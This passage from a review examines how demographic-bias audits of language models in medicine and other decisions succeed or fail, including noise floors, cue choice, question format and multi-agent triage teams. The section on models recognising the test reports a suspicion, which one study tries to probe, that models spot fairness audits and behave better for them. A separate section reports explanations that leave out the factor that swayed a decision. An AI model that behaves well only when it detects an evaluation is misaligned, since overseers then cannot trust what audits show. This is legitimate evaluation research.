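Recommendations varied far more between models than any one model's did between patients. For the same White man, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6 to 93 percent across models. A hospital's choice of model could therefore matter more for a patient in pain than the patient's race, at least in short cases like these.

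### Ten differences in radiology

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They took 286 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology* and presented each one with every combination of four races and two sexes. The models saw the medical history with either a written description of the scans or the scans themselves. Each model answered three times with each of three prompts, and radiologists marked all 123,552 answers against the published diagnosis.

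Ten of the 216 comparisons between races had a p-value below 0.05, and Black patients had the less accurate diagnoses in four of them. Horiuchi and colleagues conclude that the models exhibit racial bias, but they chose not to correct for multiple comparisons because they didn't want to miss a possible difference. Chance alone would produce about 11 results below 0.05 in 216 comparisons. Four of the 72 comparisons between men and women also fell below 0.05, where chance would produce three or four. Unbiased models could easily have given the same totals.

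The same problem affects their proposed remedy. Ten of the 14 significant differences came from a plain prompt, four from a prompt to repeat the diagnosis and reconcile the results, and none from a prompt to think step by step. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped, but the researchers counted significant results instead of testing whether the gaps between patients had shrunk. Most of those gaps were small to begin with. GPT-5 diagnosed between 80.5 and 82.3 percent of cases correctly from written findings, whichever patient and prompt they used.

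### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the task. GPT-4 had only a name to use when it priced the bicycle, while the pain cases contained symptoms, behaviour and vital signs. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, gave six models even less information and asked them to choose which of two first names should fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models preferred White, older and more popular names, though the preference depended heavily on the sentence. This is evidence of an association in the models, but treatment decisions rarely involve such a choice.

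Newer models also seem to do better on some tasks. Young and Matthews point out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated race and gender groups differently on the Q-Pain cases. A later study gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real hospital cases and found that neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Training models to follow instructions and treat people fairly may have removed the crudest differences. But the comparison is rough because the later studies also used different questions and statistics.

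Older reviews can therefore give an outdated picture. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 24 studies up to July 2024, 22 of which found some bias. It warns that researchers are less likely to publish a study that finds no bias. Its count may also be too high, since it reports racial bias in 10 of 11 studies, but its own table lists two of the 11 as finding no significant racial or ethnic bias.

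Recent models still do badly in some audits. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on how urgently emergency staff should see a child, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers added one fact at a time about the child's background and told the models to ignore such facts. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, adding the child's race or language changed the level in 53 percent of cases. This was not random variation, because the model gave the same answers each time they repeated the test without changes. Young and Matthews tested the same model on patients in pain and found almost no difference between them.

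Young and Matthews compared a Black patient with a White one, whereas Aljohani and colleagues compared the same child with and without a stated background. The distinction matters because, in Aljohani and colleagues' detailed results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, most of the effect came from mentioning race at all. Adding "White" changed the model's decision in 15.9 percent of cases, and adding "Black" changed it in 19.0 percent. The net shift was towards less urgent care in both groups and differed little between them, at 1.7 points for White children and 2.0 for Black children.

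Language had a clearer effect in that model. Stating that the family spoke English lowered the child's urgency rating three times as often as it raised it. Stating that the family needed an interpreter had the opposite effect, raising the rating in 17.1 percent of cases and lowering it in 8.8 percent. Aljohani and colleagues count the two directions separately because a flip rate alone would have hidden this difference. Delaying a sick child's care is usually the more dangerous mistake, but rushing every child who needs an interpreter would lengthen the wait for others.

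The way an auditor indicates race can also change the result. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tested 20 models by having them choose between two people for things like a job, a loan or a place in a medical queue. When the prompt stated each person's ethnicity, the models chose White candidates less often, but the gap was extremely small and disappeared when the prompt gave only names. Similarly, all six differences favouring Black patients in the pain audit came from prompts that stated the patient's race. Models may have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

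Several recent audits thus find a shift towards Black patients rather than the undertreatment that the history of medicine would suggest, but this isn't a general rule. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, reports that one recommended hospital transfer more often for uninsured patients but rated women as needing less pain medication. The direction can change with the group, the model and the decision, so an overall statement that AI favours or disfavours minorities would hide most of what the audits found.

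### What a swap can't settle

When a model calls a case urgent for a Black patient and routine for a White one, at least one answer is probably wrong, but the swap doesn't show which. If the case was urgent, the model underestimated the White patient's need, and if it wasn't, the model recommended needless treatment for the Black patient. Making the answers match wouldn't help if both were then wrong.

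An auditor therefore needs a reference. Horiuchi and colleagues used the published diagnoses to compare how often the models were right about each group. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that instead used what later happened to real patients. It found that mentioning homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. A reference is harder to find for pain. The Q-Pain expert would have given the low dose in every case, but Young and Matthews note that some patients might reasonably need more.

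Some differences may also be warranted. In Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), Nyarko gives an example from outside medicine. A chatbot might give more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names, who on average have less money and can take less financial risk. This could suit many of them but would be wrong for a wealthy user named Jamal, and asking users about their savings would work better. Nyarko argues that a company should make such a choice deliberately and not leave it to whatever the model has learned.

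Identical answers can be misleading too. In a pilot for the pain audit, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in most answers. The pilot found no bias because the models weren't assessing anyone's pain. Aljohani and colleagues guarded against this by adding facts that ought to change the decision. The model with the lowest flip rate, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on triage cases, raised the urgency every time they added that the child was having a seizure, so it could respond to the case while largely ignoring the child's background.

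Even a model that assesses patients properly can serve one person worse than another by giving both the same advice. Suppose two people with covid-19, one with light skin and one with dark skin, ask an assistant whether an oximeter reading of 95 percent means they can stay at home, and it tells both that they can. The flip rate is zero, but home oximeters miss low oxygen more often in people with dark skin, so the assistant has repeated the device's error by treating both readings as equally reliable.

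The software that predicted patients' costs would also have passed a swap test, because it did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed any score.

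## When an audit measures noise or its own design

A swap test attributes a changed decision to the change in the patient's group. That can be wrong if the model would have changed its decision anyway, or if the result depends on how the auditor signalled the group or worded the question. In 2026, several teams tested audits to see how much these factors matter.

### The same patient, ten times

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's decision changes when the same input is run again, a rate called the instability floor. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each through an AI agent that set the patient's urgency, ordered tests, reviewed the results, prescribed treatment and wrote up the visit. They recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or give an opioid. Ten runs of a case make 45 pairs, so 16 cases and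 six decisions give 4,320 comparisons. The two decisions differed in 374 of these, or 8.7 percent.

That figure is for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the floor varied widely by decision. It was 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so a vague question may account for some of the variation. All the instability came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, and the other 75 came out the same way all ten times.

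Across six models, the pooled floors ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so size did not predict the floor. A flip rate of 10 percent would be four times the floor in one of these two models and less than half the floor in the other.

In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5. Without the repeat, an auditor could easily have mistaken the six changes for evidence of bias. The pilot can't show whether there was bias, because the reference version also contained a reworded prompt.

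Removing the randomness from a model's answers does not always bring the floor to zero. A language model normally picks each word at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. This setting brought the floor to zero in three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, and to 2.7 percent in the fourth. A model that they reached over the internet still gave contradictory answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. The likely cause is that providers process many users' requests together, which produces tiny rounding differences that can change which word is picked when two are almost equally likely.

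Auditing at temperature zero also tests a different system from the one patients use if theirs runs at a higher temperature. Suppose the answer is a single word, and a race label raises the chance of admission from 49 to 51 percent. At temperature zero, the label changes the decision every time, but in ordinary use it would affect one patient in 50. If the label raised the chance from 55 to 95 percent, the audit would find no change.

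### Why a large effect can leave the flip rate unchanged

An auditor might compare the flip rate with the floor and conclude that there is no bias if the two match. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Let p be the chance that the model offers an opioid to the reference patient, and q the chance that it offers one to the same patient with a different group label. If the auditor runs each version once, the decisions differ when the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

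$$\text{expected flip rate} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

By the same reasoning, two runs of the reference version differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor. The other version's floor is 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two floors from the expected flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (q − p)². Therefore:

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (q-p)^2$$

The effect of the label, q − p, enters the flip rate only as its square, so a ten-point effect (0.1) adds just one percentage point. If the model offers the opioid to the reference patient half the time and to the other patient 60 percent of the time, the expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. The reference floor is also 0.50, so an auditor who compared the two would miss the effect.

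The table applies the formula to this case and three others.

| Chance of an opioid, reference patient | Chance, other group | Reference floor | Average of both floors | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 48% | 33% | 42% |
| 2% | 12% | 4% | 13% | 14% |

When the reference chance is exactly 50 percent, the flip rate stays at 50 percent however large the effect is. In the third row, a 30-point effect lowers the flip rate below the reference floor. Measuring the floor for both versions helps, but a modest effect is still hard to detect.

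It's better to track the direction of each change. In the worked case, 100 pairs of answers would on average contain 30 in which only the other patient gets the opioid and 20 in which only the reference patient does. The difference between these counts gives the true ten-point effect, which the total of 50 changes doesn't show. If the label had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor can treat the changes as coin tosses and calculate how often a split at least this uneven would occur by chance. This is McNemar's test. For 30 against 20 the p-value is about 0.20, which is weak evidence. The same proportions in 300 pairs, 90 against 60, give a p-value of about 0.02.

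McNemar's test needs only one run of each version per case, but it can miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases. When the label raised the chance of a decision by ten points in every case, the test detected the effect in 94 percent of audits. When the label raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected a difference in only 5 percent, about the rate expected if the label had no effect. A model that overtreated Black patients for one complaint and undertreated them for another could therefore pass the audit. To find such a pattern, an auditor has to run both versions of each case many times.

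Comparing more than two groups can also make noise look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark of hiring, lending and triage decisions, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. In an earlier draft, they divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the typical gap between two runs of the same input, and read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But six random scores spread out more than two do, on average. For noise that follows a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.53 standard deviations with six scores and 1.13 with two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 without any bias. When they measured the noise across six scores as well, the number of results above the noise fell from 32 of 40 to 10, and those 10 came from cases where the model's output hardly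 varied, which makes the ratio unreliable.

### Four ways to signal the same group

An audit's conclusion can depend on which demographic cue it uses, even when noise is not the problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer is breaking the law. The researchers signalled race with a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2.

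Signalling Black and White users with the same kind of cue shifted the answers in almost identical ways, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.66 between two different kinds of cue for the same group, so the kind of cue affected the answers more than the group did.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues produced opposite results for which race got the higher salary figure or more "yes" answers, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. If we take the majority of cues as correct, an audit with a single cue would have led to a different conclusion about race 32 percent of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often audits miss a serious bias, because the large number of prompts made even tiny differences statistically clear, many of the gaps were close to zero, and the majority of cues may be wrong.

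One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't recognize the user's group. When asked to guess users' race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99 percent of Black users when an explicit label gave their race, 9 to 36 percent when a name signaled it, depending on the list of names, and under 2 percent when earlier conversations did. An audit that relies on names may therefore find no bias because the model didn't infer the person's race.

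A cue can also affect a model's answer when the model doesn't guess the user's race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed from African American Vernacular English that a user was Black, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English prompts than any other model's did. Dialect changes a question's grammar and vocabulary, and earlier conversations add length and new topics, so these changes may explain what appears to be an effect of race.

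An audit should use several cues that real users give and report the result for each one separately. A stated race label makes sense for a tool that reads medical records in which race appears. For an assistant that people type to, dialect and stored history matter more. The dialect comparison has a weakness, since its reference was standard English, which people of every race write.

### Rating one person or ranking four

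*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found that the format of the question can change the direction of a bias. Fourteen models judged appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, and names signalled each claimant's race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian claimants. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower than White ones, and Black claimants ranked level with White ones. These effects are very small, but a researcher who used only one format could have reported favouritism or discrimination, depending on the format.

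The claimant's story mattered far more than the name. For instance, when the models divided $10,000 among claimants, they gave people who had lost a job through no fault of their own $469 more on average than people whose own choice had caused the problem.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and fixed the main test before collecting data. The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the rating advantage for Black applicants was 0.047 points, about half of what Lukk had found.

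The ranking result is firm only for hiring, where the researchers collected extra data and could then rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as the 0.067 places Lukk had found for Asian claimants. Their lending and triage tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large. The researchers also let models give tied ranks, and part of the original reversal may have come from forcing a model to rank one equal candidate above another.

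Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same scale, but the difference was too uncertain to say that order matters more. An auditor who always listed the White patient first would mistake this advantage for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided the problem by putting each group in every position equally often.

The researchers nearly made a different mistake in a side test with reworded instructions, where Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The test's schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, the kind of mix-up that swap tests are supposed to rule out. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

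### When the model recognises the test

In Lukk's experiment, the models behaved differently when the test's purpose was obvious. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the $10,000 equally every time. When each name came with a different story, it split the money equally in only 2 percent of cases, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suspects that the models recognised an audit and behaved well for it, but points out that equal shares are the right answer to identical appeals. Some of the rise may also be noise, because the average is calculated from the size of each gap regardless of which group came out ahead, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

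Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations. After a model had ranked four candidates, they showed it the same request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the applications differed only in names signalling four races, the models had ranked all four candidates equally every time, and they described a fairness or bias test in their own words 89 percent of the time. But both figures were the same when the names all came from one group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties may therefore have nothing to do with race, and the experiment can't show whether recognising a test changes a model's answer.

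The results also depended on how the researchers asked the models whether they recognized a bias test. When the researchers hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options 70 percent of the time. The models picked it 74 percent of the time for similar requests with no racial comparison, so the list was prompting the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they mentioned bias in only 2 percent of the disguised requests and in none of the requests that contained a single application.

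This offers some reassurance about medical audits that present one patient at a time, as most of those in the previous section did. It offers less about audits whose prompts state a patient's race for no apparent reason, since Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. A model's later account of a request is also poor evidence of what influenced its first answer.

### Planting a bias to see whether the audit finds it

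If an audit finds no disparity, its designers need to show that it could have detected one. One way is to plant a disparity of known size and check that the audit measures it correctly. Morla and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple program that subtracts 25 points from the score of anyone whose name signals a Black woman, and the audit has to detect that gap. A second program ignores names, and the audit has to find no flips and no gap, which confirms that the audit software doesn't create disparities of its own.

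The planted penalty was large, at 25 points on a 100-point scale. In the four sets of real hiring decisions where a group difference remained after correction, the highest and lowest groups were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart, and White men had the lowest scores. Detecting the planted penalty doesn't prove that an audit can detect a gap a tenth as large. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a better test by planting disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings. Their estimates were 0.48 for a planted 0.50 and 0.19 for a planted 0.25. For 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but the margins of error included zero, and the published effects they were testing were about as small as these two disparities.

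Planting a bias in the answers also tests only the later stages of an audit. The pilot of the pain audit would have detected a planted bias perfectly, but it couldn't have revealed a real one because the models mostly copied the patient's own rating. Planted biases therefore don't replace checks that the model responds to the case, such as the added seizure in the triage audit.

### What a null result has to report

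An audit may find no significant difference only because its sample was too small. An auditor should therefore use an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance the largest difference they are prepared to ignore (the equivalence margin), then checking whether the data rule out anything larger.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether eight models scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid differently when they had surnames associated with Chile's elite rather than common ones. Seven models showed no significant difference, so all seven might have passed a conventional audit. The study applied a stricter standard, which required evidence that any difference was within a preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Only five models met it. The results for GPT-5.4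 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano were too imprecise to rule out a larger difference. The eighth model, Llama 4 Maverick, favoured elite surnames by 0.095 standard deviations, but the uncertainty around that estimate extended beyond 0.10.

The study also checked that the models could recognise the cue. When asked directly about schools and universities, Gemini 3.6 Flash put the chance of a high-status background 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet it scored the two kinds of applicant almost identically. A failure to recognise the names therefore can't explain the similar scores. But the study has no instability floor, because a planned check of repeated runs was cancelled when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.

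To make a null result convincing, auditors need to report the equivalence margin and the range of effects that the data exclude. They should give the noise floor for each decision, measured for both versions of the patient and at the settings that real users will have. They should also report which cue and question format they used, whether the model detected the cue, and the smallest planted disparity the audit could recover. Young and Matthews met several of these requirements in the pain audit by reporting a noise floor, the smallest effect they could detect and equivalence margins alongside their null result. Morla and colleagues said their mostly null finding on the size of the gaps would be overturned if a repeat with 36 profiles and three runs of each version found that a substantial share of the gaps clearly exceeded the noise.

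The choice of margin needs a justification. A tenth of a standard deviation is a statistical convention, and a hospital can't tell from it how many patients would receive different care. As with the oximeters, a small average difference can matter a great deal near a decision threshold. For triage advice, a more useful margin would be the number of patients per thousand whose urgency level could change because of their group.

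## Auditing AI teams and real conversations

Most of the audits described so far gave one model one prepared prompt and scored its answer, but people also use AI in other ways. Developers have begun building clinical tools in which several copies of a model exchange messages about a patient before producing a joint decision. Users of general assistants write their own questions, and the assistant often already has their name stored in memory.

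### Five copies of one model

One argument for using a team of AI models is that its members will correct each other's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether this also reduces racial differences in their decisions. They turned 120 real emergency department records into short descriptions, then made versions that differed in one word, such as "Black" or "White" before "male". Each team had five copies of the same open model. The copies first answered independently, choosing a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and making five other decisions, such as whether to order a scan. Twice, they then read some of the other copies' answers and revised their own. Finally, the same model, acting as the senior doctor, read all five answers and made the decision.

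The four arrangements differed in whose answers each copy could read. In the open arrangement, every copy read all the others. In the ring, each copy read its two neighbours, and in the chain, each read only the copy before it. In the hub, one copy read the other four, and those four read only that one. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations of five models and four arrangements three times.

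All 20 combinations gave the Black version more urgent triage on average. The gap was in the same direction in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three. The table gives the arrangement with the largest gap for each model. Each row covers 360 pairs of decisions, from 120 cases in each of three runs.

| Model | Arrangement | Average gap, in triage levels | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
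|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Open | 0.069 | 35 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Qwen3 | Chain | 0.064 | 24 pairs | 1 pair |
| Llama 3.3 | Chain | 0.061 | 22 pairs | 0 pairs |
| MedGemma | Ring | 0.058 | 27 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Phi-4 | Hub | 0.042 | 23 pairs | 8 pairs |

In most pairs, the word for the patient's race made no difference. Mistral's gap of 0.069 means that changing "White" to "Black" would move a net 69 of every 1,000 patients up one level. The teams also gave Hispanic and Asian versions more urgent triage than White ones in nearly every combination.

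Wang and colleagues treat the gaps as descriptive and base their claims on the direction of the gaps, not their size. The direction is hard to attribute to chance, because random variation of the kind an instability floor measures would move decisions both ways. In all 70 pairs where Llama's teams gave the two versions different levels, across the four arrangements, the Black version got the more urgent one. The 20 combinations of model and arrangement are not independent confirmations, though, because they share the same 120 cases and only five models.

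The study's claim about arrangements is weaker. Wang and colleagues report that every model had at least one arrangement in which discussion did not reduce the gap, and that this arrangement varied by model. But the copies give their first answers before reading each other's, so the arrangement can't affect those answers. Mistral's gap in those first answers still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements, so variation between runs is about as large as the differences the study attributes to the arrangements. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion, and the simplest reading is that discussion had no effect on the bias.

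A team that mixed the five models did somewhat better, and its gap fell from 0.044 to 0.017. Wang and colleagues tested only one such arrangement, with three runs.

### Why removing race at the end didn't help

Wang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a team's bias at the last step, where one model, acting as the senior doctor, makes the decision. They told that model to ignore demographic details and, in a separate test, removed the patient's race from the text it read. Neither fix changed any combination's gap by more than about 0.02, and some gaps grew.

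One of their cases shows why. A 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest has a fever two days after a procedure. When he was described as White, all five copies of Qwen3 chose level 3. When he was described as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. The senior doctor therefore saw a unanimous choice of level 3 for the White patient and level 2 for the Black patient, and had no reason to overrule either. Removing the word "Black" at that stage would not undo the difference, just as deleting a patient's race from a laboratory report does not correct an eGFR that the old kidney equation has already raised.

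The discussion also removed a useful warning that the case was borderline. Beforehand, a careful reader would have seen this from the split among the copies reading the Black version, but afterwards the record contained only agreement.

Warning every copy about stereotypes from the start widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations, and Phi-4's average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078. The warning said that language models can give different clinical decisions by race and told the model to make sure its own did not. Wang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but the warning may have led the models to give more weight to a word that would otherwise have had little effect, and to overcorrect in favour of the Black patient.

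### Reasons that never mention race

Asking models to explain their answers may not reveal such bias. Wang and colleagues reran the open arrangement with two of the models, Qwen3 and Mistral, and had every copy write a reason for each answer. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 reasons written for those 62 pairs mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers also searched for indirect terms such as "community" and "cultural" and read a sample of 100 reasons, and they found only clinical reasons.

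The two models almost never mentioned race, whether or not it had affected the decision. Wang and colleagues remark that the reasoning looks cleanest where the decisions diverge, but their counts don't support this. Only 12 of about 23,000 reasons overall contained a demographic term. At that rate, the 1,983 reasons given where decisions diverged would contain about one mention, so finding none is unsurprising.

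These explanations need not be deceptive. Each copy saw only one version of the patient, and a fever after a procedure is a sensible reason for level 2, though it could also support level 3. An explanation can be medically sound and still omit the factor that decided the choice. Ahsan and Wallace found the same omission when they strengthened a model's internal feature for Black patients and its answers changed. Even a careful reviewer who reads explanations one patient at a time will therefore miss this kind of bias.

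### Pooling several versions of the patient

Wang and colleagues' own remedy was to make the comparison within the team. They gave each of the five copies a different version of the same patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or no race stated. The copies then discussed the case as before, and the senior doctor read their answers alongside the race-free text.

In one case, the copies that read the White, Hispanic and race-free versions began at level 4, and those that read the Black and Asian versions began at level 3. After two rounds, all five had settled on 3. In the open arrangement, the remaining gap between the copies that read the Black and White versions was 67 to 94 percent smaller than the gap between the ordinary teams' decisions. In the chain, where the copies never see all the views, the gap persisted in two models and widened in three.

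Those percentages compare two different kinds of gap. The original gap is between the decisions of two separate teams, one for each version of the patient. The new gap is between two members of the same team who have just read each other's answers, and people or models in that position tend to converge. The team as a whole makes only one decision per patient, from the same five versions each time, so the design rules out a racial gap in its decisions.

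Giving every copy only the race-free text from the beginning is much simpler and also prevents the stated race from affecting the outcome. Wang and colleagues found that this was about as accurate as their ordinary teams. So removing race early works, even though removing it late doesn't. They argue for the more elaborate method because real records contain other signs of race, such as language or country of birth, which are harder to remove. That is a fair point, but they didn't test their method on such records.

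### Identical decisions can still be wrong

For 60 of the cases, Wang and colleagues could compare the teams' triage with the level in the hospital's own record. The pooled teams matched the record in only 35 to 44 percent of these cases, depending on the model, and pooling had barely changed the match rate. With Llama, 31 percent of the pooled team's decisions were at least two levels less urgent than the record, which in a real emergency department could mean a dangerous wait. A racial gap of 0.06 levels is small compared with an average error of 0.7 to 1.0 levels for all patients.

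The hospital's record also complicates the choice of which version the team should move towards. Most of the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. Because they rated the Black version as slightly more urgent, their error was slightly lower for it in four of the five models. The team could have removed the gap by matching Black patients' triage to the White version or White patients' triage to the Black version. Either change would pass a test that checks only for identical answers, but the first would have moved the changed decisions a little further from the hospital's record, and the second would have moved them closer.

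The hospital's record is also an imperfect reference. If its staff gave Black patients lower priority than they needed, a model that matched the record would repeat that mistake.

Wang and colleagues reject the view that the extra urgency is a welcome correction for American medicine's frequent undertreatment of Black patients. They object because the shift follows a label rather than a need, and because an emergency department that sees one patient sooner makes another wait. Their objection is sound for these cases, in which the symptoms were word for word the same. It would be weaker if Black patients' records routinely understated how ill they were, as family histories did in the colorectal cancer data, but the experiment provides no evidence on that.

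### Fairness towards the person asking

In all these cases the model assesses a patient described by someone else, but people who use an assistant at home are usually asking for themselves. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and contrast it with fairness towards people whom a system ranks or screens. They worked at OpenAI and had access to real ChatGPT conversations. At the time, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15 percent of chats, mostly because its memory feature had stored it.

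The researchers took 1.1 million opening messages from users and generated new replies to them, varying only the stored name. They used just the first message because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A second model, GPT-4o, sorted many of the messages into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or giving medical advice, and then compared the replies.

GPT-4o's main job was to judge whether a pair of replies reflected a harmful stereotype. When the researchers told it which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, it flagged almost any difference, and often flagged the same pair again with the genders reversed. They therefore hid the names and made it work out which reply would stereotypically go to whom. They also subtracted the stereotypes that arise by chance:

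$$\text{net rate} = P(\text{replies fit the stereotype}) - P(\text{replies reverse it})$$

Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The model suggested childhood education 5 percent of the time with the name Anthony and about half the time with the name Ashley. A random pair of replies, one for each name, therefore fits the stereotype in about 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 percent of cases, and reverses it in 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent, for a net rate of 45 percent. If both names had produced an even split, each probability would be 25 percent and the net rate zero. Changing "5" to "some" in the request made the effect disappear.

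To check GPT-4o's judgement, the researchers asked crowd workers to rate a sample of replies to public chats. The correlation between the workers' average ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86 for gender, 0.76 for comparisons of Black and White users, 0.75 for Asian and White users, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White users. The method therefore provides much better evidence about gender bias than about some kinds of racial bias.

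Across a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 1 in 1,000 for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested. GPT-4o's assessments showed no significant differences by gender or race in how accurate, clear or complete the replies were, but they showed slight differences in style. For example, GPT-4o picked the reply to the female name as the one in simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

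The finding on quality offers limited reassurance about health advice. GPT-4o judged accuracy by reading the replies, without a doctor's verdict or any record of what was wrong with the user. If it shared a blind spot with the models it was judging, it would miss the resulting errors, and most of those models were closely related to it and came from the same company.

These results are from 2024, but the test is still in use. The system card (safety report) that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in 2026 describes a version with more than 600 prompts, chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o still does the grading. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate of bias in ordinary use. That conversion may not hold for a new model, which could show bias on different prompts than GPT-4o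 mini did. The test compares only male and female names, so it does not measure racial bias.

### Tone when nobody is refused

Two users can get the same facts but different advice. "See a doctor today" and "you might consider seeing a doctor" recommend the same action, but a worried person could easily act on one and not the other. An audit that records only the recommended action would count them as equal.

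In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in career advice. They sent 30 questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, asking each question as eight kinds of user who stated their age group, gender and whether they were born in the United States or had immigrated. Neither model ever refused to help. The researchers counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" and scored how positive each reply sounded. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older US-born women, and Llama sounded less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

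The evidence for these differences is thin. The hedging gap is at most half a word in a reply of about 150 words. The study compared every pair of identities on four measures in two models, for a total of 224 comparisons, and about 11 of those would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone. The lowest p-value among the gaps it highlights is 0.012, which would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, even within one model and one measure. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so some of the variation may be noise. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call the findings exploratory. Their distinction is the better contribution, because a model that never refuses anyone could pass an audit of access and still answer some users less plainly.

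In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for studying how assistants treat the people they are talking to. They say that most bias tests assume a neutral user, whereas an assistant with a memory picks up clues about who its user is. They propose measuring several features of each reply, including how complete and how technical it is, and choosing those measures in advance.

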